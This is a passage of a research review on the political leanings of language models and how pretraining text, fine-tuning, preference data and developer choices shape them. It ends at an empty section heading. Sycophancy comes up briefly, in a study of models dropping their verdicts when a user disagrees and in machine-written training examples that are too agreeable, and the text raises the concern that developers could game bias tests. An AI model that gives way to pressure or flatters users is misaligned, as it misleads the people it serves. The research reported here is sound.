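In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, a study they later extended to Olmo 3, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training text of three models whose developers have published it. They randomly sampled up to 500,000 documents from each collection, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with Gemma settling disagreements.

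| Collection | Model and stage | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pythia 12B, pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 11B, pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 7B, first stage of pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 7B, second stage of pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
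| Preference pairs | Olmo 3 7B, preference optimisation | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

The Pile's ratio of 2.55 applies to only about one document in sixteen. The rest are neutral, and most of those are unrelated to politics.

The labels are imperfect. On news articles that people had already labelled, the method caught 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones but only 59 per cent of the left-leaning ones, so it may undercount the left. It could also overcount the left, because neutral documents are so common that rare mistakes add up. If the method wrongly labelled 1 per cent of the Pile's neutral documents as left-leaning, they would make up about a fifth of its left-leaning total, and the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would be about 2. A check that doesn't use these labels supports the direction of the result. In Dolma 3, Dolmino 3 and RefinedWeb, articles from left-leaning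 news outlets outnumber those from right-leaning ones.

The two sides also tend to write about different subjects. Minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing are typical of the left-leaning documents, while taxation, gun laws, policing and Christianity are typical of the right-leaning ones. A model could therefore learn to associate Christianity with right-wing writing, which might link its religious answers to its political ones. The researchers did not count religious and secular documents, so their figures don't directly measure a secular lean.

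### Whether models match their own training text

Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and environmental protection. A collection's score on an issue is (S − O) / (S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it. For example, 75 supporting and 25 opposing documents give a score of 0.5. To score the models, they reused the 239 voting-advice statements from Ceron's earlier study and collected 2,160 answers to each, across 72 combinations of wording and instructions.

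Across seven pairs of a model and its training data, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88. The lowest correlation, 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile, was not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to Pythia's many invalid answers.

These correlations are limited evidence that a model's pretraining text shaped its stances. Each one rests on only eight issues, and five of the seven pairs involve versions of Olmo 3. The four pretraining collections also have very similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model should match a collection it was never trained on almost as well as its own. The results show that models' stances resemble those in English-language web text generally, but they can't show that a particular collection produced them. The researchers also warn that the correlation does not establish a cause.

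The left-to-right ratios are no better at predicting differences between the models. The Pile has the highest ratio of the four pretraining collections, yet Pythia, which was trained on it, was the only model that slightly favoured a restrictive migration policy.

An earlier comparison has a similar problem. In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) searched five collections for documents about 32 US Supreme Court cases and had Llama 3 70B rate how far each document supported the court's decision. Two chat versions of the first Olmo 7B had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with their own pretraining text. But GPT-4o, whose training text is secret, also correlated significantly with the same collection.

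Most of the eight models' opinions did not correlate significantly with those of surveyed Americans, so on these cases the models resembled what people write online more than what the public thinks. Llama 3 70B was an exception, because it matched Democratic voters (0.48) about as well as it matched the collection closest to its training text (0.53).

### Experiments that change the text

Changing the text while keeping the model the same gives stronger evidence. The best-known early experiment is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, which continued the pretraining of two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three came from news sites and three from the discussion site Reddit, with one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing collection from each source. Left-wing text generally moved the models' Political Compass scores towards the left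 or the liberal end, and right-wing text moved them the other way. The largest shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts.

Most of the other shifts were small, and training RoBERTa on more text, or on the same text more times, did not push it to the extremes. Kamal and colleagues later found that even neutral text often shifts Political Compass scores, so a shift alone is weak evidence that a model has absorbed a political view. But that finding does not as easily explain why the earlier shifts were generally toward the text's political leaning.

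In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on much newer models. They trained copies of Qwen 3 8B and 32B on 52,304 political articles from Wikipedia, and other copies on the matching articles from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians from the two encyclopedias. By these ratings, Grokipedia favoured the economic right and Wikipedia favoured social liberals.

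Elbouanani and colleagues tested models in conversation rather than with a questionnaire. Simulated users with left-wing or right-wing values argued with each model for five turns, and the researchers recorded whether the model finally accepted the user's argument. They assigned the users' positions, so a left-wing and a right-wing user might both oppose a tax rise, one because it would burden workers and the other because the state was overreaching. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models accepted the left-wing users' arguments, after adjustment for the position defended and other differences.

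| Model | Original | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 16.2 | 13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 14.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

Training on Grokipedia removed the left-wing users' advantage in both models. The reversal in the smaller model is too small to distinguish from zero. The advantage in the 32B model also shrank after training on Wikipedia, so some of the change probably comes from further training of any kind. Comparing the effects of the two encyclopedias accounts for this, because the amount of training was the same.

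Each copy processed about 170 million tokens, while Olmo 3's first stage used up to 5.9 trillion. A relatively small amount of text added late can therefore cancel a lean. But the experiment doesn't show where that lean came from, since the original Qwen models had already gone through post-training.

Training a model from scratch on different text avoids this difficulty. Talkie, which The Economist's survey found unusually conservative and religious, is a 13B model pretrained on 260 billion tokens of old English-language text (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model trained on Classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. These models show that learning to predict text does not by itself produce modern liberal views. However, old text lacks both later knowledge and later opinions, so the comparison cannot separate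 their effects.

### Measuring surprise at party speeches

Questionnaires suit base models poorly, so *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) offers only weak evidence of their leanings when it places three of them near the political centre. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how well models predict the speeches and manifestos of different parties. Base models are trained to predict text, so they can do this without understanding a question or following an instruction.

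Their main measure is perplexity, which is higher when a text surprises the model more. For a text of L tokens to which the model assigns probability P, it is

perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ P) / L).

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is P = 1/256, or 2⁻⁸, so the perplexity is 2^(8/4), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

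How well a language model predicts a passage depends on the text it was trained on. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports that Talkie's base model needs 1.14 bits per byte to encode text from before its cutoff date, but about 1.6 for later text, which it predicts less well.

Lerner and Yvon tested base and chat versions of five models in 37 languages. Longer texts are easier to predict per character, so they gave each party a similar mix of text lengths. For manifestos in ten languages, they ranked five families of parties by how predictable their texts were. A family that always came first would score 4, one that always came last would score 0, and equal treatment would give every family 2. These are the scores for the two Llama base models:

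| Party family | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Socialist and other left | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Liberal | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The other base models also predicted social democrats best and nationalists worst, and the chat versions gave similar rankings. Conservatives came second in every base model, so the ranking doesn't reflect a simple preference for the left. On speeches to the European Parliament, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had almost the same perplexity for the main centre-left group (17.7) and the main centre-right group (17.8). The Greens scored 21.0, almost as high as the members who belonged to no group (21.7). Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a small Eurosceptic group on the right, scored 17.9, so size and respectability don't fully explain the scores either.

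Low perplexity indicates familiarity rather than agreement. A party's speeches may be predictable because its ideas are common in the training text, because its politicians use stock phrases, or because newspapers often quote them, even to criticise them. Some of the manifestos may also have been in the training data. Perplexity is therefore better evidence of which political language a model has learned well than of which side it would take. Differences in perplexity still matter in practice, because models also tended to translate the less predictable groups' speeches less well.

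### How model size could matter

A larger model might just reproduce the mixture in its training text more accurately. In the earlier example, its support for the policy would approach 65 per cent and then stop rising. The Llama results partly fit this account. The 70B base model was better than the 8B base model at predicting both the centre-left group in the European Parliament and members without a group. Perplexity was about 30 per cent lower for each, so the balance between them hardly changed. In Portuguese parliamentary speeches, however, the gap between the Socialist Party and the far-right party Chega widened from 60 to 71 bits per text.

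A larger model might also be better at inferring from small clues what kind of person is writing. Suppose the wording of a question is four times as common among left-leaning writers as among right-leaning ones. The probability that the writer is left-leaning then rises from 64 to 88 per cent (odds of 1.77 to about 7.1), and support for the policy rises from 65 to 81 per cent. A small model that misses the clue would keep its support at 65 per cent. If the wording were instead four times as common among right-leaning writers, the larger model's support would fall to 41 per cent.

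On this second account, a larger model can lean further than its training text as a whole, in whichever direction the clues point. Its answers within a single run should also be consistent with each other, as one author's would be, so the correlations across runs that Libovický proposes could help test this account. Gurgurov and colleagues likewise suggest that larger models may pick up subtler patterns in their training text.

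The closest thing to a direct test concerns stereotypes rather than politics. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained four sizes of BERT, an older type of model, from scratch on different collections of text. The sizes ranged from only 11 to 110 million parameters. Among the models trained on Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web, larger ones completed sentences about groups such as Muslims and elderly people more negatively. Among those trained on Wikipedia, larger ones associated occupations more strongly with one gender.

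Both trends matched the training text. Common Crawl contained more negative language about the groups, and Wikipedia's articles about occupations contained more male pronouns. *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias* (2023) also reports that, on one test, stereotypes about gender, race and religion grew stronger with size in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text. These findings support the idea that the text determines the direction of a bias and model size determines its strength, but stereotypes in such small models may be a poor guide to political answers in large ones.

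In the encyclopedia experiment, switching from Wikipedia to Grokipedia changed the left-wing users' advantage by 14.4 points in Qwen 3 8B but only 8.5 in the 32B model. If larger models always absorbed the politics of their text more strongly, the 32B model would have changed more. The same amount of additional text may have less effect on a larger model's existing behavior, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

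### When a lean appears during pretraining

Developers of open models often publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. If the pretraining text causes a lean, researchers should be able to watch it develop across checkpoints and see whether it changes when the mix of documents changes. No study appears to have tracked the direction of political answers this way, and the related work on morality measures something else.

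In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. They gave each one a short account of someone's behaviour, followed by a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" that they had written as if it were the model's own. A user then disagreed, and they measured whether the model changed the verdict. This shows how easily a model changes its verdict when a user disagrees, but not which moral views it favours.

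At the end of Olmo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, an opposing opinion made the model 24 percentage points more likely to change its verdict. The next stage introduced text containing instructions, and after only 2,000 steps the effect had grown to 59 points. A model's answers can therefore change abruptly when the training data changes, even before post-training.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Olmo 2 1B to tell moral from neutral sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The classifiers began to succeed once the model had trained for about 1,000 steps. They could make distinctions that depend on context, such as between lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him, after about 5,000 steps, or roughly half a per cent of the model's training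 text.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that the arrangement of six moral foundations in the same model also forms within the first few thousand training steps. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that base models already represent these foundations. These results don't show a moral leaning, because a model can represent loyalty and betrayal clearly without giving loyalty much weight in its judgments.

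Measuring one would require actual answers, or the probabilities of opposing continuations, for many questions at many points in training, with several neighbouring checkpoints at each point. Huang and Cai found that the verdicts most sensitive to pressure often differed from one pretraining checkpoint to the next, and political answers might fluctuate as much.

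## What post-training and developers' choices contribute

Post-training can turn the same base model into assistants with quite different political positions. Much of the difference seems to come from supervised fine-tuning, even when nobody chose the example conversations for their politics. Some developers have also changed their models' leanings on purpose, with mixed success.

### Values during supervised fine-tuning

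In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models (Llama 3 at 3B and 8B, and Qwen 3 at 4B and 8B) through post-training, saving copies at regular intervals. Each copy answered 550 questions on 11 topics in free text, five times per question. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic (here, immigration), oppose it or stay neutral. A model's position on a topic is the average of these estimates across the topic's questions, and the difference between two copies' positions shows how far the model has moved.

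Researchers fine-tuned language models on two popular collections of examples. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. Training on WildChat raised Llama 3 3B's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and nearly all of this change came in the first 9 per cent of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

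The models were largely copying their training examples. When the researchers classified the relevant examples in the same way, 72 per cent of WildChat's were neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. Both collections are meant to teach models to follow instructions rather than to teach political views. GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides, and models trained on its conversations learned to do the same. Developers often train new models on text from existing ones, which could help explain why assistants from different companies answer political questions so similarly.

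Alpaca's supportive answers may reflect agreeableness rather than a political view. Bhatia and colleagues point out that machine-written training examples are often too agreeable. A model that endorses whatever topic a question raises will look left-wing on immigration and climate action, just as a habit of agreeing can distort a Political Compass score.

If Olmo 3 copies its example conversations as closely, its left lean should grow at this stage, because the conversations tilt further left than its pretraining text. But very few of them lean either way, so most of what the model learns from them is unrelated to politics.

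### When preference data moves values

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two standard collections of preference pairs, using three methods. They conclude that this stage rarely changes a model's values much, though some of the changes they measured are not negligible. On abortion, immigration and climate change, every method lowered the probability of a neutral answer, by 0.05 to 0.24. The probability of a supportive answer on climate change rose by up to 0.27.

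The changes were mostly smaller than in fine-tuning because the preferred and rejected answers in these collections tend to differ in style rather than values. For example, if 60 per cent of the preferred answers and 58 per cent of the rejected ones support immigration, independently of each other, then only the preferred answer supports it in 25 per cent of the pairs, which pushes the model towards support. In 23 per cent, only the rejected answer does, which pushes the model away from support and almost cancels the first effect.

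To see what happens when values do differ, the researchers had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. The effect of these pairs depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model, tries to increase

log(π(a) / π₀(a)) − log(π(b) / π₀(b)),

where a is the preferred answer, b is the rejected one, π is the model's current probability of giving an answer and π₀ is its probability before this stage. When the preferred answers supported immigration, Llama 3 3B's probability of support rose by 0.53. When they opposed it, the model moved only part of the way. The formula suggests a reason. Only ratios count, so an answer that starts at 2 per cent can double in probability and still be rare.

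The older method, which uses a reward model, changed support for immigration by at most 0.02. It penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, and weakening this penalty produced larger shifts. A third method, SimPO, raised support by 0.15. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, but stops widening the gap once it is large enough.

Preference data can change a model's values if the paired responses express different values and the training method allows large changes. The models studied were small and had simple post-training, whereas commercial developers use more data and more stages. However, Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as evidence that supervised fine-tuning also matters most for the safety behaviour of a large commercial model.

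### Base models and assistants compared

An older way to study post-training is to compare a base model with the finished assistant. Santurkar and colleagues did this in 2023 with 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Their alignment score is 1 if a model's answers have the same distribution as a group's, and 0 if the two are as far apart as the answer scale allows. The table shows six OpenAI models. The last column is the score for liberals minus the score for conservatives.

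| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (base) | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
| davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.001 |
| text-ada-001 | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.716 | 0.715 | 0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.767 | 0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.038 |

The base model davinci matched moderates best, and text-davinci-003 matched liberals best. But text-davinci-003 matched conservatives, moderates and liberals less closely than davinci did. Its score was 0.090 lower for conservatives and 0.053 lower for liberals, partly because it put almost all its probability on one answer. For example, it gave a probability above 99 per cent to approving of Joe Biden, and no large group of people approves of him that uniformly.

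The table also allows a rough comparison between the effects of size and post-training. The davinci models have several hundred times as many parameters as the ada models, and their values in the last column differ by 0.013 for the base models and 0.019 for the 001 versions. Post-training changes the value by 0.037 from davinci to text-davinci-003. These differences are small and have no margins of error, and the smaller models' answers may also have depended less on what the questions said. Still, in this early family, successive rounds of post-training seem to have mattered more than a several-hundredfold difference in size.

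The shift did not extend to every subject. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, though liberal overall, expressed conservative views on religion.

David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found a left-wing lean in most conversational models, but only after fine-tuning. Because base models handle questionnaires so poorly, Rozado did not conclude that fine-tuning creates the lean. He also did not take the results as evidence that companies had introduced it deliberately. He did show that a modest amount of further fine-tuning could move a model to a chosen part of the political spectrum. His later study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), includes two models made this way, Leftwing GPT and Rightwing GPT.

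*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) asked models about the American presidential candidates and measured how positive the answers were, instead of using a questionnaire. It compared three base models, including Llama 3 70B, with their chat versions. The preference for Joe Biden over Donald Trump was stronger after post-training.

In some more recent models, post-training has made neutral answers more common. Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, collected 4,600 posts on X by about 200 politicians from 23 countries. They used five different prompts to ask models for their stance on a post, with "support", "oppose", "neutral" and "not sure" as the possible answers. The table gives the share of neutral answers and how well the answers agreed across the five prompts.

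| Model | Neutral answers, base and chat (%) | Agreement, base and chat (%) | Agreement without neutral or unsure answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1 and 22.1 | 60.8 and 49.5 | 67.8 and 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 and 11.4 | 56.9 and 61.7 | 70.1 and 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 5.1 and 16.2 | 56.5 and 54.2 | 63.0 and 70.3 |

Gemma's agreement fell by 11 points after post-training, but it hardly changed when the researchers excluded neutral and unsure answers. The chat version therefore switches mainly between taking a side and not taking one, rather than between the two sides. Across the chat models in the study, few neutral answers stayed neutral under all the prompts, and most models still supported posts by American Democrats more often than posts by Republicans.

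This is compatible with Faulborn and colleagues' results, which *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) summarises as showing that base models were often close to neutral and chat models further left. Post-training can make a model neutral more often and also shift its remaining answers to the left. Suppose a base model takes the left-wing side in 50 per cent of its answers, the right-wing side in 47 per cent and neither in 3 per cent, and post-training changes these figures to 55, 23 and 22. The chat model is neutral far more often, but on a questionnaire with no neutral option, the share of left-wing answers would rise from 52 to 71 per cent, assuming the ratio of left-wing to right-wing answers stays the same in each model.

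### Partisan structure inside a neutral model

A model that gives neutral answers may still represent political differences internally. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for such differences in Llama 3.1 8B. She ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the chat version and trained a simple classifier on its activations to tell the parties apart. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the classifier would identify which was which about 93 per cent of the time. It also defines a direction in the model's activations, so any text can be scored by how far it lies along that direction.

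Tam then gave the base and chat versions 84 opening phrases to continue. The base model often took a side, but not always the same one. It continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and called abortion access "a right, not a privilege". The chat version described Medicare for All neutrally and listed arguments for and against abortion access. Its scores also covered a narrower range, 0.40 compared with 1.75 for the base model.

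Next, Tam split the activations into 32,768 components, called features, and identified five that corresponded to recognisable party politics. Some of the phrases activated these features in the base model, but none did in the chat version. Adding the feature for anti-Biden rhetoric made the base model call the federal government's diversity programmes "a joke", while the chat version still described them neutrally. But in an earlier experiment, pushing the chat version along the whole partisan direction made its text more partisan. Tam concludes that post-training disconnects a model's partisan knowledge from its answers without removing that knowledge.

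The experiments clearly show that the chat version still represents party differences, because Tam trained the classifier on that version. They are less conclusive about whether the base model has the same structure. Tam warns that the base model's scores can't be read as political positions without a classifier trained on its own activations. The study also covers only one 8B model. Any model that can summarise American politics needs to represent the difference between the two parties, and it can do so without leaning towards either.

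Tam suggests that the left-wing lean in other studies may come from questionnaires that force a model to choose. Forced choices can explain some of the lean, but not the slant that American readers noticed in models' written answers. Research on race offers a closer parallel to the idea that models are neutral only on the surface. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* describes a 2024 experiment in which models showed little prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but substantial prejudice when only a person's dialect indicated their race. The difference was especially large in models trained on human feedback.

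### Changing a model's politics on purpose

In July 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. A New York Times comparison, cited by Brookings, found that the July version's answers were further right than the May version's on more than half of a set of political questions, especially those about government and the economy.

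In Brookings' own tests, Grok moved right on the Political Compass, but the Pew Research Center's political quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

Gab went further with Arya, which was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both axes of the Political Compass. Pew's quiz placed it in the group furthest to the right, "faith and flag conservative". But when Brookings asked it each of 80 questions three times, its answers differed on 34 of them, and it sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "strongly agree". Later, in half of its answers to the Washington Post's questions, Arya gave only left-leaning arguments. Its training may therefore have changed which option it picks more than how it explains an issue.

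Restricting a chatbot's sources does not necessarily make its answers conservative. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on the search engine Perplexity and cites only a handful of conservative outlets, but it scored left of centre on both quizzes. The articles it cited often had little to do with the question, which may be why they had little influence. Search results had more influence on Grok 4.7's voting recommendations.

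Other experiments make it less likely that these partial failures mean language models naturally resist being moved to the right. Rozado moved models to the right with modest resources, and training on Grokipedia removed the advantage that Qwen 3 gave to left-wing users. Arya's erratic answers could reflect poor fine-tuning by a small company. Successive versions of Grok are also hard to interpret, because outsiders don't know what else xAI changed.

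### Models from different countries

The clearest national difference concerns China. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues asked nine models about 24 disputed issues. Five of these concerned Chinese policy on minorities, Xinjiang, Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands. DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on all five, while the other eight models did so in 3 of their 40 answers.

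DeepSeek's answers agreed with the rest on many other subjects, such as support for equal rights for women and for promoting democracy abroad. DeepSeek and six other models answered that religion should not play a role in organising social life and politics, while Grok 3 mini and Mistral 7B answered that it should. But five of the nine models changed their answer when the researchers reworded the question about religion, so this division is not firm.

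DeepSeek looks less partisan when it is writing than when it has to take a side. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, asked two American and two Chinese models for letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, in English and Chinese. In English, 34 per cent of DeepSeek V3's texts on China-related issues took a critical stance, almost the same as GPT-4o mini's 33 per cent. In Chinese, the figures fell to 15 per cent for DeepSeek V3 and 18 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Averaged over all issues, the models' stances varied slightly more with the language than with the model's country of origin. The country of origin mattered relatively more on issues concerning the United States.

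Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, investigated which stage of training produces national preferences. They compared the base and chat versions of seven models with 7B to 9B parameters, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The models read short accounts of disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers also asked which had acted less justifiably, and kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answer usually switched to the other country, as it should if the model has a real preference.

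The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, but its chat version favoured China with odds of about 18 to 1. After post-training, all three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable.

Bladon and Bent conclude that such preferences originate in post-training. The result for Qwen is convincing, but the general claim goes too far. If each model were equally likely to move in either direction, at least six of the seven would fit this pattern, or its reverse, by chance one time in eight. The other three Chinese chat models ended up roughly neutral or slightly unfavourable to China. Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that base models may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

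Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) make the broadest claim about developers' influence in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages, without mentioning opinions. Each model then read its own description in a new conversation and judged what the writer thought of the person. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities, while Chinese models were especially critical of China's opponents. Models from the same country also differed. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that Google's Gemini favoured progressive values and Grok leaned towards conservative nationalism.

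The pattern fits the paper's title, but the researchers did not measure the creators' views. Different training text or government pressure on developers could produce the same pattern, even if the engineers disagreed with the result. Buyl and colleagues also found differences between models from the same country. Alibaba's Qwen gave answers with a more international outlook than those of Baidu's chatbot, which focused more on Chinese perspectives.

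### Developers' tests and government rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have published tests of political bias that do not place a model on a left-right scale. OpenAI's test uses about 500 prompts and checks each answer for five kinds of bias. Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" test makes the same request from opposing political sides and checks whether the model treats the two alike, either helping with both or declining both. Anthropic's test covers 60 categories and nine types of task, according to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

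Brookings objects that neither company has explained its test well enough for outsiders to judge whether a developer could game it. The objection is weaker for Anthropic, which has released its prompts. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used them to test several companies' models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was even-handed in 91 per cent of pairs, GPT-5.5 in 90 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 82 per cent and Grok 4.3 in 53 per cent.

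A model can score high on this test by helping a conservative and a liberal equally well with their essays, and still lean left when someone asks a neutral question. GPT-5.5 did well on the test, yet most of its short answers to the Washington Post gave only the left's arguments.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which limits federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings points out that the order counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological, so people who accept those concepts may not regard a compliant model as neutral.

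A memo from the Office of Management and Budget turned the order into contract terms in December 2025. Agencies must treat compliance as a condition of payment and be able to end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. They had until March 2026 to update their procedures. Edwards (2026) adds in *White House AI Action Plan* that agencies should avoid making vendors disclose a model's weights (its parameters).

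The Pentagon followed in October 2026 with standard wording for its own contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors must respond within 15 business days to a written notice about a possible violation. Officials may also ask how a company trained and tested its model. These reports describe paperwork and complaint procedures but no test score that models must reach, so much depends on which answers officials decide to challenge. The rules still give developers a financial reason to adjust political answers in post-training. Brookings ran its tests in 2025, before the contract terms took effect, so the results can't show whether developers have done so.

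### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues propose a remedy based on the idea that political bias often shows in unequal treatment. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Christianity, it produced a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and stressed how much Muslims differ from one another. Either answer might seem reasonable by itself, so the inconsistency appears only when someone compares them.

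The researchers measure this with 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism. The sentiment consistency score is high when the model describes both sides in a similar tone, and the helpfulness consistency score is high when it does what the user asked without evasion. A model could score well on tone by hedging about everything, or on helpfulness by writing propaganda for anyone who asks, so the researchers require high scores on both.

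Researchers trained Qwen 3 14B with reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. For half the prompts, more helpful answers earned a higher reward. For the rest, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each answer with one left-leaning and one right-leaning example and rated it from 1 (left) to 5 (right). A rating of 3 earned the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a separate helpfulness score, so an evasive answer earned little even if it was perfectly balanced.

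Training raised Qwen's sentiment consistency from 21 to 62 per cent and its helpfulness consistency from 52 to 95 per cent, as judged by GPT-5.5. The best commercial model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47 and 88 per cent. Qwen also rose from 82 to 98 per cent on Anthropic's test, which the researchers had not used in training. A prompt alone did not work as well. Anthropic's published instruction to be even-handed improved Claude's sentiment consistency but reduced its helpfulness by about as much.

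The helpfulness score is an average over all the answers, so a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score 50 per cent, the same as a model that half-helped both. The result on Anthropic's test is therefore better evidence of equal treatment.

The method also defines balance as the midpoint between two machine-written examples about American politics. If one example is more extreme than the other, the midpoint shifts. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the middle position on an issue may not be the one most people hold. The training did not mainly target the model's own positions. Its policy preferences became somewhat more centrist but stayed in roughly the same range.

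### What follows for model size

These studies show that capability does not determine a model's lean. The chat models Bladon and Bent studied were all of similar size, but some clearly disfavoured China and one strongly favoured it. Phan and colleagues made a 14B model more even-handed than much larger commercial ones. Bhatia and colleagues gave the same base model different positions on immigration by changing the example conversations it was trained on.

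Capability could still influence a model's lean before post-training, since post-training can override an earlier lean without proving that there was none. A direct test would be to fine-tune base models of many sizes on identical, politically balanced examples. If the larger models still ended up further left, post-training could not be the reason. Bhatia and colleagues used the same examples for models of different sizes, but their range of 3B to 8B is too narrow to show much of a trend.

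Post-training may vary with size among commercial assistants. The largest models are usually a company's main products, so they may receive more post-training than the small ones, and more careful attention to their political answers. Developers rarely publish enough detail to check this. Small models may also learn from larger ones, as Gemma 3 did, and so inherit part of their post-training. A trend with size could therefore reflect how much post-training each model received, or how well it learned the values in its training examples.

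Osman and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that larger models look further left because they answer more consistently. Agreement between a model's answers to their five prompts rose steadily with size in only one of four families, a set of Qwen-based models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model. In Gemma 3 it was 48 per cent at 1B, 64 per cent at 4B and 50 per cent at 12B. Leaving out neutral and unsure answers did not produce a general trend either. However, a model that supports every post gets a perfect agreement score, so a small model's high score may reflect a tendency to support any post. None of the models in this comparison had more than 14B parameters.

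## Whether truth-seeking or intelligence itself would produce the lean

Developers can move a model's politics in either direction, but some researchers argue that a model would lean left even if nobody pushed it to. They attribute the lean to getting the facts right, to training to avoid harm, or to intelligence itself. One experiment supports the argument from facts, although much of the lean it found was on issues that facts alone cannot settle. The other two arguments rest on premises that many conservatives, religious believers and philosophers reject.

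### The argument from truth

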